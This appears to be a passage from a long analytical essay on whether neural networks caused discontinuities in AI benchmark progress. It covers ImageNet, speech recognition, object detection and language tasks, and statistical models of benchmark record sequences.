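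The 17.0% error rate on the 2010 photographs came from a single network, while the 16.4% in the contest came from averaging the predictions of five. A single network had an error rate of 18.2% on the 2012 photographs, so the 2012 test seems to have been about 1.2 points harder for this design, and the contest scores probably understate its advantage a little. The test probably changed less in 2011, since members of the Xerox team scored 25.7% on the 2010 photographs and won the 2011 contest with a similar method and almost the same score.

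The next table repeats the calculation for different versions of the result. Top-1 error counts only the program's first guess.

| Scores used for AlexNet and the earlier trend | Raw error | Log error | 1/error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, average of five networks (16.4%) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Contest, average of seven networks, two of them trained on extra photographs (15.3%) | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 7.1 years |
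| Contest, one network (18.2%) | 2.2 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 2010 photographs, top-5 error (17.0%) | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 2010 photographs, top-1 error (37.5%) | 4.9 years | 5.6 years | 6.4 years |

Switching from top-5 to top-1 error raises the raw figure more than any other choice in the table. The top-1 record had fallen only from 47.1% to 45.7% by 2011, so the earlier trend was slower and the same network looks further ahead. The organisers found that both measures ranked the entries in the same order, but the size of the winner's lead differs by a factor of two between them.

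All of these figures treat the results as exactly one year apart, and because the trend is so short, changing the gaps by a few months makes a large difference. The 25.7% result appeared in a conference paper in mid-2011, and the AlexNet paper came out in December 2012. If the first two results on the 2010 photographs were nine months apart and the last two were eighteen months apart, the discontinuity in top-5 error drops to 1.1 years on raw error, 1.8 on log error and 2.8 on 1/error.

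The size of the step also depends on how many improvements a team combines in one entry. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much several of their techniques reduced top-5 error. Averaging five networks removed 1.8 points, and averaging over ten versions of each photograph removed 1.3. Doubling the network's width and spreading it over two graphics cards removed 1.2. Two changes to the layers removed another 1.2 and 0.3. If these effects simply add up, which is only roughly true, the same network without them would have scored about 22%. That would still have won in 2012, but by the contest trend it would have been only half a year ahead on raw error. If the team had entered the simpler version in one contest and the full version in the next, the record would have fallen in two moderate steps.

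### The wider investigation

AlexNet was one of 21 case studies, in which AI Impacts examined 38 trends.

| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Number judged robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 14 |

The 14 large and robust discontinuities came from ten events, because some inventions caused a discontinuity in more than one trend. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. Another was the first nuclear weapons, about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive.

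AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so it treats these totals as a loose upper bound on how common they are in technology generally. It collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a reward and partly by searching for images of abrupt graphs. Even among trends chosen this way, 18 of the 38 had no discontinuity of ten years or more. On average, large robust discontinuities made up 14% of a trend's total progress.

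More than three quarters of the discontinuities of ten years or more were not robust. AlexNet's jump would have had little chance of being labelled robust at any size, because the trend before it was only one year long. AI Impacts describes the shape of that trend as "entirely ambiguous" and used a straight line for simplicity. A four-year lead over such a short trend could easily be noise. Chess ratings, the only other AI trend in the investigation, had risen steadily for more than two decades before they jumped in 2008. That jump was four or five years ahead of the trend, about as much as AlexNet's, but it stands out clearly because of the longer history.

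A threshold of ten years also requires a much larger improvement in a fast field than in a slow one. A result that arrives one year after the last would have to cut the error by a factor of 2.7 to be ten years ahead at the ImageNet contest's pace before 2012, and by a factor of about 270 at its pace from 2012 to 2015. The threshold suits bridges and ships, where a decade often brought modest progress, but it would miss nearly any leap in a field that removes 40% of its remaining errors every year.

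### Why the verdicts differ

Constantin and AI Impacts used the same scores, but Constantin called 2012 a discontinuity and AI Impacts did not. Constantin meant that the line on her graph visibly broke and that neural networks were suddenly well ahead of other methods. AI Impacts asked whether AlexNet was more than ten years early. An estimate that AlexNet was about four years early on log error is consistent with both views, because a four-year jump can be a visible break and still fall far short of ten years.

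Ott and colleagues reach a third conclusion by looking at the overall shape of the curve. They use ImageNet as their example of continuous growth, as opposed to benchmarks where progress stops, or stops and then resumes in a burst. ImageNet fits that description because the winning error fell every year, but the category doesn't depend on how much it fell in any one year.

The later results support a change of slope better than a one-off leap. Between 2010 and 2015 the winning error fell by an average of 34% a year. A line with that slope, starting from the 2010 score, passes through 12.3% in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4% was about eight months behind that line, although a line drawn in 2012 would have put it four years ahead. Against the 2010–2015 trend, the unusual year is 2011, when the error fell by only 9%. Changes of slope also tended to coincide with discontinuities in the wider investigation.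 Of the fifteen trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a discontinuity.

This matters for the debate about advanced AI because people in it sometimes mean different things by "discontinuity". *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, an online post about that debate, quotes Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who wrote that she usually means one system doing much better than the one before it. According to the post, the real disagreement is over whether early human-level systems will come from existing designs improving along their usual curves or from new designs on much steeper ones. AlexNet looks like a mild case of a new design on a steeper curve, even though it fails the ten-year test.

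In a 2021 response to Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of a sudden gain with gradual precursors. He thought it contained little new technology but broke the trend in playing strength. In 2016 he had estimated that it was at least ten years ahead of that trend, which would make it a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

In the follow-up discussion, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman mentioned AlexNet, together with the move of neural networks to graphics cards, as an example of an unusually favourable jump in technology. He thought AI would be disproportionately likely to pass a given milestone during such a jump, but would still pass most milestones at other times.

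If graphics cards were the main cause, as LeCun suggested, years of earlier progress may be the wrong unit for measuring the jump. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further gains simply from faster cards and larger datasets. A more informative measure might be how much extra computing power or training data the 2011 methods would have needed to match AlexNet. If ten times as much would have been enough, the new design was worth about a tenfold increase in computing power or data. If no amount would have been enough, AlexNet achieved something the 2011 methods could not have reached by scaling up, and years of progress can't express a jump of that kind. A SOTA curve doesn't contain this information, so someone would have to run the old methods again.

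## Curves for speech, object detection and language as neural methods arrived

Speech researchers came close to making such a measurement in 2011, when they replaced one part of a speech recogniser with a neural network and kept the rest. Neural networks replaced earlier methods in object detection two or three years later, and in language tasks more gradually.

### Speech

A speech recogniser for phone calls cuts a recording into short slices, estimates which speech sound each slice contains, and looks for a likely sequence of words. For years, recognisers usually estimated the sounds with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents each sound by a set of bell curves fitted to engineered features. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

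In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network that still took engineered features as input. On phone calls from a 2003 NIST evaluation, the word error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both systems were trained on 309 hours of calls, and neither adapted to the speaker. This was a fair test of the network, but Gaussian systems could do much better than 27.4% with more data and processing.

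*Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) reports the steps in between and the score of the team's own best Gaussian system. It also gives results for a NIST test from 2000 that uses Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers on a set topic.

| System | Training speech | Word error, 2003 calls | Word error, 2000 Switchboard calls |
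|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 309 hours | 27.4% | 23.6% |
| Neural, one hidden layer | 309 hours | 29.4% | 26.0% |
| The same, with neighbouring slices as extra input | 309 hours | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Neural, seven hidden layers | 309 hours | 19.6% | 17.1% |
| The same, with two refinements to training | 309 hours | 18.5% | 16.1% |
| The same, adjusting to each speaker | 309 hours | 16.9% | 15.5% |
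| Best Gaussian, adjusting to each speaker, several passes | 2,000 hours | 18.6% | 17.1% |

The best Gaussian system had an error rate of 18.6% on the 2003 calls. The neural network lowered this to 18.5%, or to 16.9% if it also adjusted to the speaker. The larger drop is a relative reduction of 9%, and the smaller would barely show on a SOTA curve. Other groups' systems had error rates of 17–18% on similar calls.

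Without adjusting to the speaker, the network matched a system that used about seven times as much training speech and far more elaborate processing. It therefore greatly reduced the data needed for that result, though it improved on the record only slightly.

The simplest network in the table did worse than the Gaussian system with the same data, so researchers who had tried only that network would have concluded that neural networks performed worse. The biggest improvement came from spreading the same number of weights across seven hidden layers instead of one, which removed 24% of the errors.

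The trend before 2011 is harder to establish. Grace reprinted a chart of speech tests, a version of which is on NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page. Progress on conversational speech seemed to have levelled off by 2009 on that chart, but the tests used different recordings. In NIST's autumn 1997 evaluation, the best entrants got 35.1% of the words wrong on one set of Switchboard calls and 53.7% on calls between friends and relatives. If we compare that 35.1% with the best Gaussian system's 17.1% on calls from the 2000 test, errors fell by about 5% a year up to 2011, though this is only a rough guide because the calls were different.

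Later neural systems used the same 2000 calls, so their results are easier to compare. The error rate on the Switchboard part fell from 15.5% in 2011 to 8.0% in 2015 and 5.5% in 2017. It fell by about 15% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On this evidence, neural networks changed the slope of the speech curve more than they caused a one-off drop.

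For the whole 2000 test, which includes calls between friends and relatives, Papers with Code's *Speech Recognition on swb_hub_500 WER fullSWBCH* lists error rates of 11.9% in 2016, 10.3% in 2017, 7.8% in 2020 and 6.8% in 2021, all from neural systems.

It is less clear where the curve should end. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured an error rate of 5.9% for professional transcribers on the Switchboard calls and reported that their system had reached human parity. IBM researchers then made their own measurements and concluded that people might do considerably better. Familiar voices may also help programs on this test, since 36 of its 40 Switchboard speakers appear in other calls in the training data. This overlap doesn't explain the 2011 gain, because the network reduced errors by about the same proportion on the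 2003 calls, which had no repeated speakers from the training data.

### Earlier neural results on TIMIT

Neural networks had already set records on TIMIT, a smaller speech benchmark. It contains recordings of people reading sentences aloud, with a label for each speech sound, or phone. The score is the share of phones a program gets wrong.

A recurrent network reached an error rate of 26.1% in 1994, and a combination of Gaussian classifiers reached 24.4% in 1998. *Deep Belief Networks for Phone Recognition* (2009), by Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton, reported 23.0%. Dahl and other members of the same Toronto group lowered the rate to 20.5% in 2010. The 2009 network made about 6% fewer errors than the 1998 Gaussian record, and the 2010 network made about 16% fewer.

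Between the work on TIMIT and Switchboard, Dahl, Yu and colleagues adapted the phone recognition networks to a large vocabulary for spoken business searches. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* describes the system. The paper appeared in a journal in January 2012, but Seide and colleagues were already building on the work in 2011 and cited its 16% reduction in errors.

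The Switchboard result looks less sudden given this history. The neural advantage over Gaussian systems was 6% and then 16% on TIMIT, 16% on business searches, and either 33% or 9% on phone calls, depending on the comparison system. The TIMIT results had shown two years earlier that neural networks were ahead on at least one speech task. They are evidence of how the method developed, but they can't fill the gap in the Switchboard curve, because recognising phones in clear read speech is a different task from transcribing a phone call.

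### Object detection

In the PASCAL VOC contest, programs drew boxes around objects from 20 categories. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The score, mean average precision, is out of 100 and is higher if a program finds many of the objects with few false alarms.

The contest had two sets of rules for detection. Entrants in competition 3 could train only on the supplied photographs, while those in competition 4 could also use outside data.

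The skipped scores in Eckersley and Nasser's import log separate the two. Only three of the 34 scores come from neural networks, all from 2014 and all under the rules that allow outside data. The table shows the log's best score for each publication year.

| Year | VOC 2007, supplied data | VOC 2007, outside data | VOC 2010, supplied data | VOC 2010, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35.4 | – | 36.8 | – |
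| 2011 | 36.0 | – | 34.1 | – |
| 2012 | 43.7 | 29.0 | – | 33.1 |
| 2013 | 41.7 | – | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| 2014 | – | 59.2 (neural) | 40.4 | 53.7 (neural) |

The 2007 and 2010 scores belong on separate curves. The photographs differ, and the organisers changed the formula for average precision in 2010, according to a retrospective by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues.

*What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, an amateur's set of plots from Entropic Thoughts, describes "years of nothing" in object detection before a sudden rise in 2012 or 2013, and then a rise in speech recognition. In the log, object detection improved slowly during those years, and the speech result came before the rise in detection.

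Some of the slow progress may have come from extra training data. On the 2009 test photographs, the best score rose gradually for most categories from 2009 to 2012. The organisers increased the training set from 7,054 photographs in 2009 to 11,540 in 2011. They added none for detection in 2012, and *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) reports that the 2012 systems did no better than those of 2011. One year is weak evidence, but this result is what we would expect if the engineered methods had depended on new data.

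Girshick and colleagues' own system, R-CNN, ended the slow period. It picks out about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object and passes each through a network with AlexNet's design. The network first learns to label ImageNet photographs, a step called pretraining, and then trains further on the smaller VOC set. Simple classifiers, one for each category, identify what each region shows.

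On VOC 2010, R-CNN scored 53.7, which was 13.3 points above the previous year's record. Engineered methods had raised the record by 1.2 points a year since 2010. By AI Impacts' formula, R-CNN was 10.1 years ahead of the trend, just over the ten-year threshold that AlexNet missed.

This figure depends on which version of the R-CNN paper is used. The 53.7 comes from the version prepared for a June 2014 conference. In the first version, from November 2013, R-CNN scored 43.5, only 3.1 points above the record and about two years ahead of the trend. Girshick and colleagues then raised the learning rate at the start of training on VOC, showed the network a margin around each region, and added a stage that corrects the position of the boxes. Under Eckersley and Nasser's instructions, contributors use the first version's date and scores when a revision improves on them, or enter each notable version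 separately. Entering both versions gives the curve two steps, seven months apart, with most of the gain in the second. The first step understates R-CNN somewhat, because the previous record of 40.4 included a correction for context that R-CNN did not use. Without that correction, the record-holding method scored 36.6.

On VOC 2007, R-CNN's lead over the earlier trend depends on one doubtful row in the log. The log lists a score of 43.7 for an engineered method from 2012, but two engineered methods from late 2013 scored 40.5 and 41.7. Either later researchers overlooked the 2012 result, or it isn't comparable, perhaps because it covers fewer categories. Without it, R-CNN's score of 58.5 is 7.0 years ahead of the trend. Including it makes the earlier trend twice as steep and reduces the lead to 1.6 years.

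### How much came from outside data

The supplied-data columns show no leap because they contain no neural results. To find out what R-CNN would have scored under those rules, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) trained it without ImageNet in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They tested it on VOC 2007 without the stage that corrects the bounding boxes.

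| Training data | Score on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|
| VOC 2007 only (13,000 labelled boxes) | 40.7 |
| VOC 2007 and VOC 2012 (about 37,000 boxes) | 52.3 |
| ImageNet, then VOC 2007 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, then VOC 2007 and VOC 2012 | 59.2 |

Trained only on the supplied data, the neural detector scored 40.7, slightly below the 41.7 of the best engineered method from 2013. The box correction added about four points to the full system. If it had added as much to this version, the neural detector would have been roughly on the trend for engineered methods. ImageNet pretraining contributed 13.4 points, so nearly all of the leap on VOC 2007 depended on more labelled pictures.

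That doesn't make the leap an artefact of the rules, because engineered methods could also have used outside data, though nobody entered the outside-data detection contest in 2012. The best comparison with engineered features is probably a University of Amsterdam system that picked out regions in the same way. It scored 35.1 on VOC 2010, while R-CNN scored 50.2 without the box correction. A large part of what neural networks added was the ability to learn useful features from a million photographs of something else.

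Nearly tripling the number of VOC boxes raised the score almost as much as pretraining on ImageNet did. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) later found that detectors could often reach the same accuracy without pretraining. A curve should therefore show the amount of training data next to every score. An engineered method with 37,000 boxes might also have improved, but none of these comparisons tested that.

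A SOTA curve also leaves out weaker neural detectors. DetectorNet, which used the same network design as R-CNN, was trained only on the VOC 2012 photographs and scored 30.5 on VOC 2007. Researchers had already been using convolutional networks to find faces for about two decades. A separate neural curve for VOC would therefore start below the engineered one, though it would still rise steeply between 2013 and 2014.

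### Language

In January 2017, Constantin looked for a similar break in language tasks and found none. She used the Association for Computational Linguistics' wiki, where researchers list the best results on many benchmarks.

Its longest useful series is for question answering, where a program ranks sentences by how well they answer a question. The score is again mean average precision, which has a maximum of 1.

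| Year | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.427 | Engineered |
| 2007 | 0.603 | Engineered |
| 2010 | 0.609 | Engineered |
| 2013 | 0.709 | Engineered |
| 2014 | 0.711 | Neural |
| 2015 | 0.746 | Neural |
| 2016 | 0.780 | Neural |

The first neural record beat the previous one by 0.002. From 2013 to 2016 the record rose by 0.024 a year, compared with 0.018 a year from 2007 to 2013 and 0.033 a year from 2010 to 2013. Progress therefore continued at about the old rate with neural methods, as Constantin concluded. Neural and earlier methods also overlapped, since the 2013 system took some of its features from a neural language model.

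Constantin saw a discontinuity around 2006, which must be the rise from 0.427 to 0.603. This rise is probably weak evidence about progress, because the researchers who reported 0.603 had built the dataset themselves and run the 2005 method on it as a comparison. The step therefore compares their new method with their own version of an old one.

In paraphrase identification, a program decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. A neural network held the record in 2011 with an F1 score of 83.6. In 2013, a method based on matrix factorisation, a standard statistical technique, overtook it with 85.9. Constantin found that scores rose steadily over the decade, with no special gain from neural networks.

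The third task used analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Constantin described roughly linear improvement up to the level of an average applicant, without neural methods. But a program had already answered 56% correctly in 2006, compared with 57% for the average applicant, so there was little room for further improvement up to that level in the following decade.

For translation, she had contest scores, but they could not show whether progress was smooth or sudden. The best score for Arabic to English on BLEU, the automatic measure of translation quality, was 0.48 in NIST's 2008 evaluation and about 0.4 in 2012. Translation programs had almost certainly not become that much worse, so the difference must come largely from the texts used. Google's 2016 neural system translated out of English, so its scores could not be compared with those from either contest. Human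 judges clearly preferred it to Google's older system.

Scores on a fixed set of news articles from 2014 give a better picture. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best score for translating them from English into German was 20.7 in 2014, from a system that pieced together phrases. Neural systems reached 23.0 in 2015, 26.3 in 2016 and 28.4 in 2017. These were gains of two or three points a year, and Ernest Davis's colleague had thought two points very hard to gain. Neural translation started behind in at least one language pair. From English into French, the first strong neural system scored 34.8 in 2014, below the existing record of 37.0. It is uncertain whether progress was faster than before, because there are no earlier scores on these articles.

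### Language after 2018

In 2018 Google released BERT, a neural network that learns from a large amount of ordinary text before it trains on a particular task. This is pretraining, which earlier networks did on ImageNet photographs. BERT set records on eleven language tasks at once.

Neural language models had a surprisingly modest effect on the older curves. BERT scored 89.3 on paraphrase identification, 3.4 points above the 2013 record. The record had been rising by 1.15 points a year until then, so BERT's score was about two years behind the earlier trend. A successor reached 92.3 in 2019, still slightly below the trend. On the SAT analogies, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 65% correctly in 2020, nine points above the 2006 result.

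Question answering improved more abruptly. In 2019 a pretrained network raised the record on a cleaned version of the dataset from 0.875 to 0.943, cutting the error by more than half.

A curve for one task doesn't show that a single network made all these gains. Earlier record-holders usually worked on one task, while BERT needed only a short period of extra training for each, and GPT-3 answered the analogies after seeing a few examples. If there was a leap in language around 2018, it was largely in the number of tasks one program could do.

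### Testing Constantin's verdicts

Constantin's essay also covered games, and the table sets her verdicts on neural methods beside the evidence from before they arrived.

| Field | Verdict in January 2017 | Comparable earlier results | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labelling | Jump | Two ImageNet contests | Some categories replaced |
| Speech | Jump | Many tests, on different recordings | Headline comparison not with the best system |
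| Question answering | No gain above trend | Records from 2007 to 2013 | New dataset in 2007 |
| Paraphrase | No gain above trend | About a decade | None known |
| Analogies | Steady rise, no neural methods | About a decade | None known |
| Translation | Unclear | Very few | Texts and language pairs |
| Chess and Go | No gain above trend | Decades | Faster computers |
| Atari games | Unclear | None | – |

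Both jumps are in fields where the earlier trend is short or broken. The fields with longer series mostly show no neural gain above trend. This may partly be because a new result can easily depart from a short trend. The evidence for a jump in speech is the weaker of the two. The jump appears when comparing systems with equal training data, but the record error rate on phone calls fell by only about 9%.

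The conclusion about question answering is the best supported, as long as the series starts in 2007. The conclusion about analogies is not evidence about neural networks, since none had competed. The chess ratings were consistent enough and covered enough years to show a trend, but the only neural program Constantin could include was Giraffe, from 2015, which played at about the level of the best programs of the late 1990s. One program gives little indication of how fast neural chess programs were improving.

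The essay did not cover object detection, which would have strengthened her case for a jump in vision. Detection has a longer series of results before neural networks than ImageNet does, and R-CNN's lead on VOC 2010 is larger than AlexNet's on ImageNet when measured in years of progress. The main complication is that detection switched from supplied to outside data at the same time as it switched to neural networks.

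Constantin suggested that neural networks might be better suited to images and sound than to symbols, and her curves fitted that idea at the time. But in December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a neural program that had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs.

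## Statistical models of many record sequences

Grace described the risk of choosing benchmarks because their progress was remarkable. Two studies reduce this risk by analysing hundreds of record series from Papers With Code together. Their findings are easier to interpret when compared with what records would look like if methods never improved.

### Records from luck alone

Suppose every attempt at a benchmark is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution of scores. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best so far, so the nth is a record with probability 1/n. The physicist Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, gives the expected number of records after n attempts:

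1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Ten attempts produce 2.9 records on average, a hundred produce 5.2, and a thousand produce only 7.5, regardless of the shape of the distribution.

The waits between records grow quickly, typically by a factor of about e, or 2.7, each time. If the last record came at attempt 100, the next has an even chance of coming by attempt 200 and a one-in-ten chance of coming after attempt 1,000.

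At ten attempts a year, the first decade would produce about five records on average and the second fewer than one. The curve would show a burst of early progress and then a plateau, perhaps with a sudden step years later, even though nobody had made a breakthrough or reached a ceiling.

Real records often keep coming, and Krug describes two possible reasons. The number of attempts may grow. If it doubles every year, about half of all attempts to date were made in the current year, so a record is set in about half of all years. Alternatively, the attempts may get better. Suppose there is one attempt a year, the average score rises by c each year, and the random variation in scores follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with spread b. The chance of a record in any year then approaches 1 − exp(−c/b), which is 63% if c equals b and 10% if c is a tenth of b.

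Yang tried the first explanation on Olympic records. He estimated that the pool of potential athletes grew by about 8% between Games, which would produce a record in any one event at only about 7% of Games. Actual records were much more frequent, so later researchers added a steady improvement in performance to the model.

A stream of AI records is therefore weak evidence of better methods if the number of papers is growing fast. Some records may also be too small to distinguish from noise. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a review that found no significant difference between the top three models on MS MARCO, a search benchmark.

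### A steady trend seen at intervals

Missing results enlarge the steps in a reconstructed curve, and so do infrequent contests. In an invented series, a new record lowers the error rate by one point every four months.

| Date | All records | January contest only | Every second record missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| May 2001 | 19% | – | – |
| September 2001 | 18% | – | 18% |
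| January 2002 | 17% | 17% | – |
| May 2002 | 16% | – | 16% |
| September 2002 | 15% | – | – |
| January 2003 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| **Size of each step** | **1 point** | **3 points** | **2 points** |

All three versions fall by three points a year, so none of the steps is ahead of the trend. Someone who looks only at the size of single gains, or who counts records instead of years, would still think progress in the contest was three times as jumpy as it was.

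### Erdil and Sevilla's power law

Erdil and Sevilla analysed record sizes by record number rather than by year. They started with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible, because its record series are much longer than those of AI benchmarks. They had 1,731 records from 25 categories. The average improvement shrank with each successive record, following a power law.

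They then fitted a similar model to 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, taken from Papers With Code in November 2021. All the scores were percentages, such as accuracy or error rate. They report that each benchmark had at least eight records, but this must be a mistake, because the benchmarks averaged fewer than four improvements each.

If L(t) is the log-odds of the error rate at the t-th record, the model is:

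log(L(t) − L(t+1)) = α + β log t + ε

The t-th improvement therefore has a typical size of exp(α) × t^β, and the random term ε makes the actual improvement larger or smaller. Each benchmark has its own α, which sets the typical size of its first improvement. All benchmarks share the exponent β, which sets how fast the improvements shrink. Because β is estimated from all the benchmarks together, the model can be fitted to a benchmark with only three or four improvements using information from the others.

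Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the 254 benchmarks with at least four records, leaving out the last improvement on each. The exponent was −0.57, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.46. The table shows what the fit implies for an average benchmark.

| Improvement | Typical size in log-odds | New error rate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 16.8% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 18.5% |
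| Tenth | 0.06 | 19.1% |

They tested the model by predicting the improvements they had left out. Its error was 16.9% on a measure that gives large misses extra weight, compared with 24.0% for always predicting no change. This is a real gain, but the baseline is easy to beat because every item in the test was an improvement, so predicting no change was always wrong.

An alternative model, in which each improvement is a constant proportion smaller than the last, had an error of 17.3%. The two models are hard to tell apart on short series. If the first improvement has size 1, the power law gives 0.67, 0.53 and 0.45 for the next three, while a constant proportion chosen to match the fourth improvement gives 0.77, 0.59 and 0.45. These differences are much smaller than the random variation, which typically makes an improvement up to about three times larger or smaller than predicted. By the tenth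 improvement the models would differ by a factor of three, but few benchmarks have that many improvements, and the longest series has 13.

Erdil and Sevilla say they are confident that improvements diminish, but not that the improvements follow a power law. Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, says in its summary, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, that they failed to find definitive evidence for a power law.

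Longer series have since appeared, including one from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025, stayed near 3 until July, and then fell by another 20%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the contest had passed 70 records by early 2026. The contest measures training time instead of accuracy, so it cannot settle which statistical model fits benchmarks best. But the stall in 2025 shows that someone with only a few records could easily mistake a temporary pause for a limit on progress.

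An exponent below −1 would also mean that improvements shrink so fast that their total approaches a limit. With an exponent of −0.57, the total grows without limit, so Erdil and Sevilla suggested that AI benchmarks were far from their ceilings, unlike speedruns, whose exponent was close to −1. However, the fit required at least four records, so it excluded any benchmark that reached its ceiling after two or three, which weakens the suggestion.

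### How often the model expects a leap

The model's random term has a standard deviation of about 1.1 in natural logarithms, so a result two standard deviations above the prediction is about nine times the predicted size. From this kind of calculation, Erdil and Sevilla estimated that an improvement ten times as large as recent ones happens at most about one time in fifty. The actual errors agree fairly well with this estimate, since about 2% of forecasts were off by a factor of more than 7.4.

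At a rate of one in fifty, the 1,552 improvements in the collection would include about 30 such leaps, so they would be rare on a single benchmark but not across the whole field.

The estimate covers only single large gains, not lasting changes of slope. Progress switched suddenly from slow to fast in only a few of the 25 speedrun categories, and no category clearly had two such switches. Erdil and Sevilla thought these were too few cases to model. Lasting changes would be even harder to find in AI benchmarks, which have much shorter series.

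They also considered whether records could come from luck at a constant rate of attempts, as in the calculation above. Each wait between records would then be e times as long as the last, so if the first wait were a day, the tenth would be about 22 years. This explanation fails because the waits in both of their datasets were roughly constant or grew slowly.

More recent records look even less like lucky draws at a constant rate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Thirteen reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, set records on it between September 2024 and June 2026. The first six waits between records averaged 65 days, and the last six averaged 41.

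The economist Charles Jones has proposed how the luck model could still produce records at a steady rate. If researchers can combine N known ideas in 2^N ways, the number of possible attempts grows exponentially as ideas accumulate. Erdil and Sevilla object that someone who can freely choose both the rate of attempts and the distribution of scores can fit any series of records, so a good fit would explain very little.

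### Three shapes of curve

Ott and colleagues used a later copy of the same archive, from July 2022, and studied the shapes of whole curves. Only about half of their benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and they limited this analysis to curves with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which had several metrics.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
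|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| A stall, then a leap | 241 | 22% |

To compare curves of different lengths and metrics, Ott and colleagues gave each curve a value for every day by carrying the last record forward until the next one. They rescaled each curve to range from 0 to 1, then stretched or compressed it to a standard length. They sorted the curves into the three groups using a self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar items together.

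The rescaling removes all information about how large the gains were and how long they took. A rise in accuracy from 90.0% to 90.5% can have the same shape as a rise from 10% to 60%, and a four-month stall can look the same as a four-year one.

The top of the rescaled curve is the best result so far, so the curve's shape can change when new results arrive. If the series of winning ImageNet scores stops in 2012, AlexNet's gain makes up 80% of all progress and the curve looks like a stall followed by a leap. If the series continues to 2015, the same gain makes up 38% and the curve looks much steadier. Ott and colleagues treat ImageNet as an example of steady growth, but someone using their method in late 2012 might have reached the opposite conclusion.

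The choice of scale also matters here. Suppose a program's error rate halves every year, from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. In raw accuracy, which Ott and colleagues would have used for such a benchmark, more than half of the total gain comes in the first year and only 7% in the last. The accuracy curve would probably fall in the group with early gains and little change afterwards.

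Carrying the last record forward across gaps in the data can make steady progress look like a stall. Suppose accuracy rises by ten points a year for four years, from 50% to 90%. The archive has results from the start and from three, six and nine months later, then none until the end of the four years.

| Time since start | Accuracy in the archive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 months | 52.5% |
| 6 months | 55% |
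| 9 months | 57.5% |
| 4 years | 90% |

All five results lie on a straight line, but with forward filling the curve stays at 57.5% for more than three years and then leaps by 32.5 points. If the first and last records are present, missing records between them can only lower the filled curve, so gaps make a curve more likely to be grouped with those that stall and then leap.

Drawing straight lines between records would avoid this but would also hide real leaps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data both ways, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster when each record is carried forward. Its main conclusions were the same either way. Ott and colleagues don't report a similar check, so it is unclear how many of the 241 curves would change group.

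### How complete the archive is

Ott and colleagues estimated how many records were missing from the archive. They chose 20 datasets at random, half from vision and half from language, and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a random sample of 365 and judged that 14 reported a record. If the other papers were similar, about 291 papers reported records. The archive had records from 95 papers, or 33% of that estimate.

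The estimate of 3.8% (14 of 365 papers) is imprecise, with a standard 95% interval of 2.3% to 6.3%. The researchers chose the sample size to get a margin of error of five percentage points, which would be reasonable for a share near one half but is larger than the share they were estimating.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers with a record | 2.3% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
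| Papers with a record, out of 7,595 | 175 | 291 | 481 |
| Share held by the archive | 54% | 33% | 20% |

The definition of a hit adds more uncertainty. The paper describes looking for results that were records at the time but missing from the archive. If the 14 hits include only missing records, the 95 archived papers must be added to the estimated 291, and the archive's share falls to about 25%. But the researchers used the archive to judge what had been a record. If it lacked an earlier, better result, they could have counted an ordinary result as a record, which would make the archive look less complete than it was.

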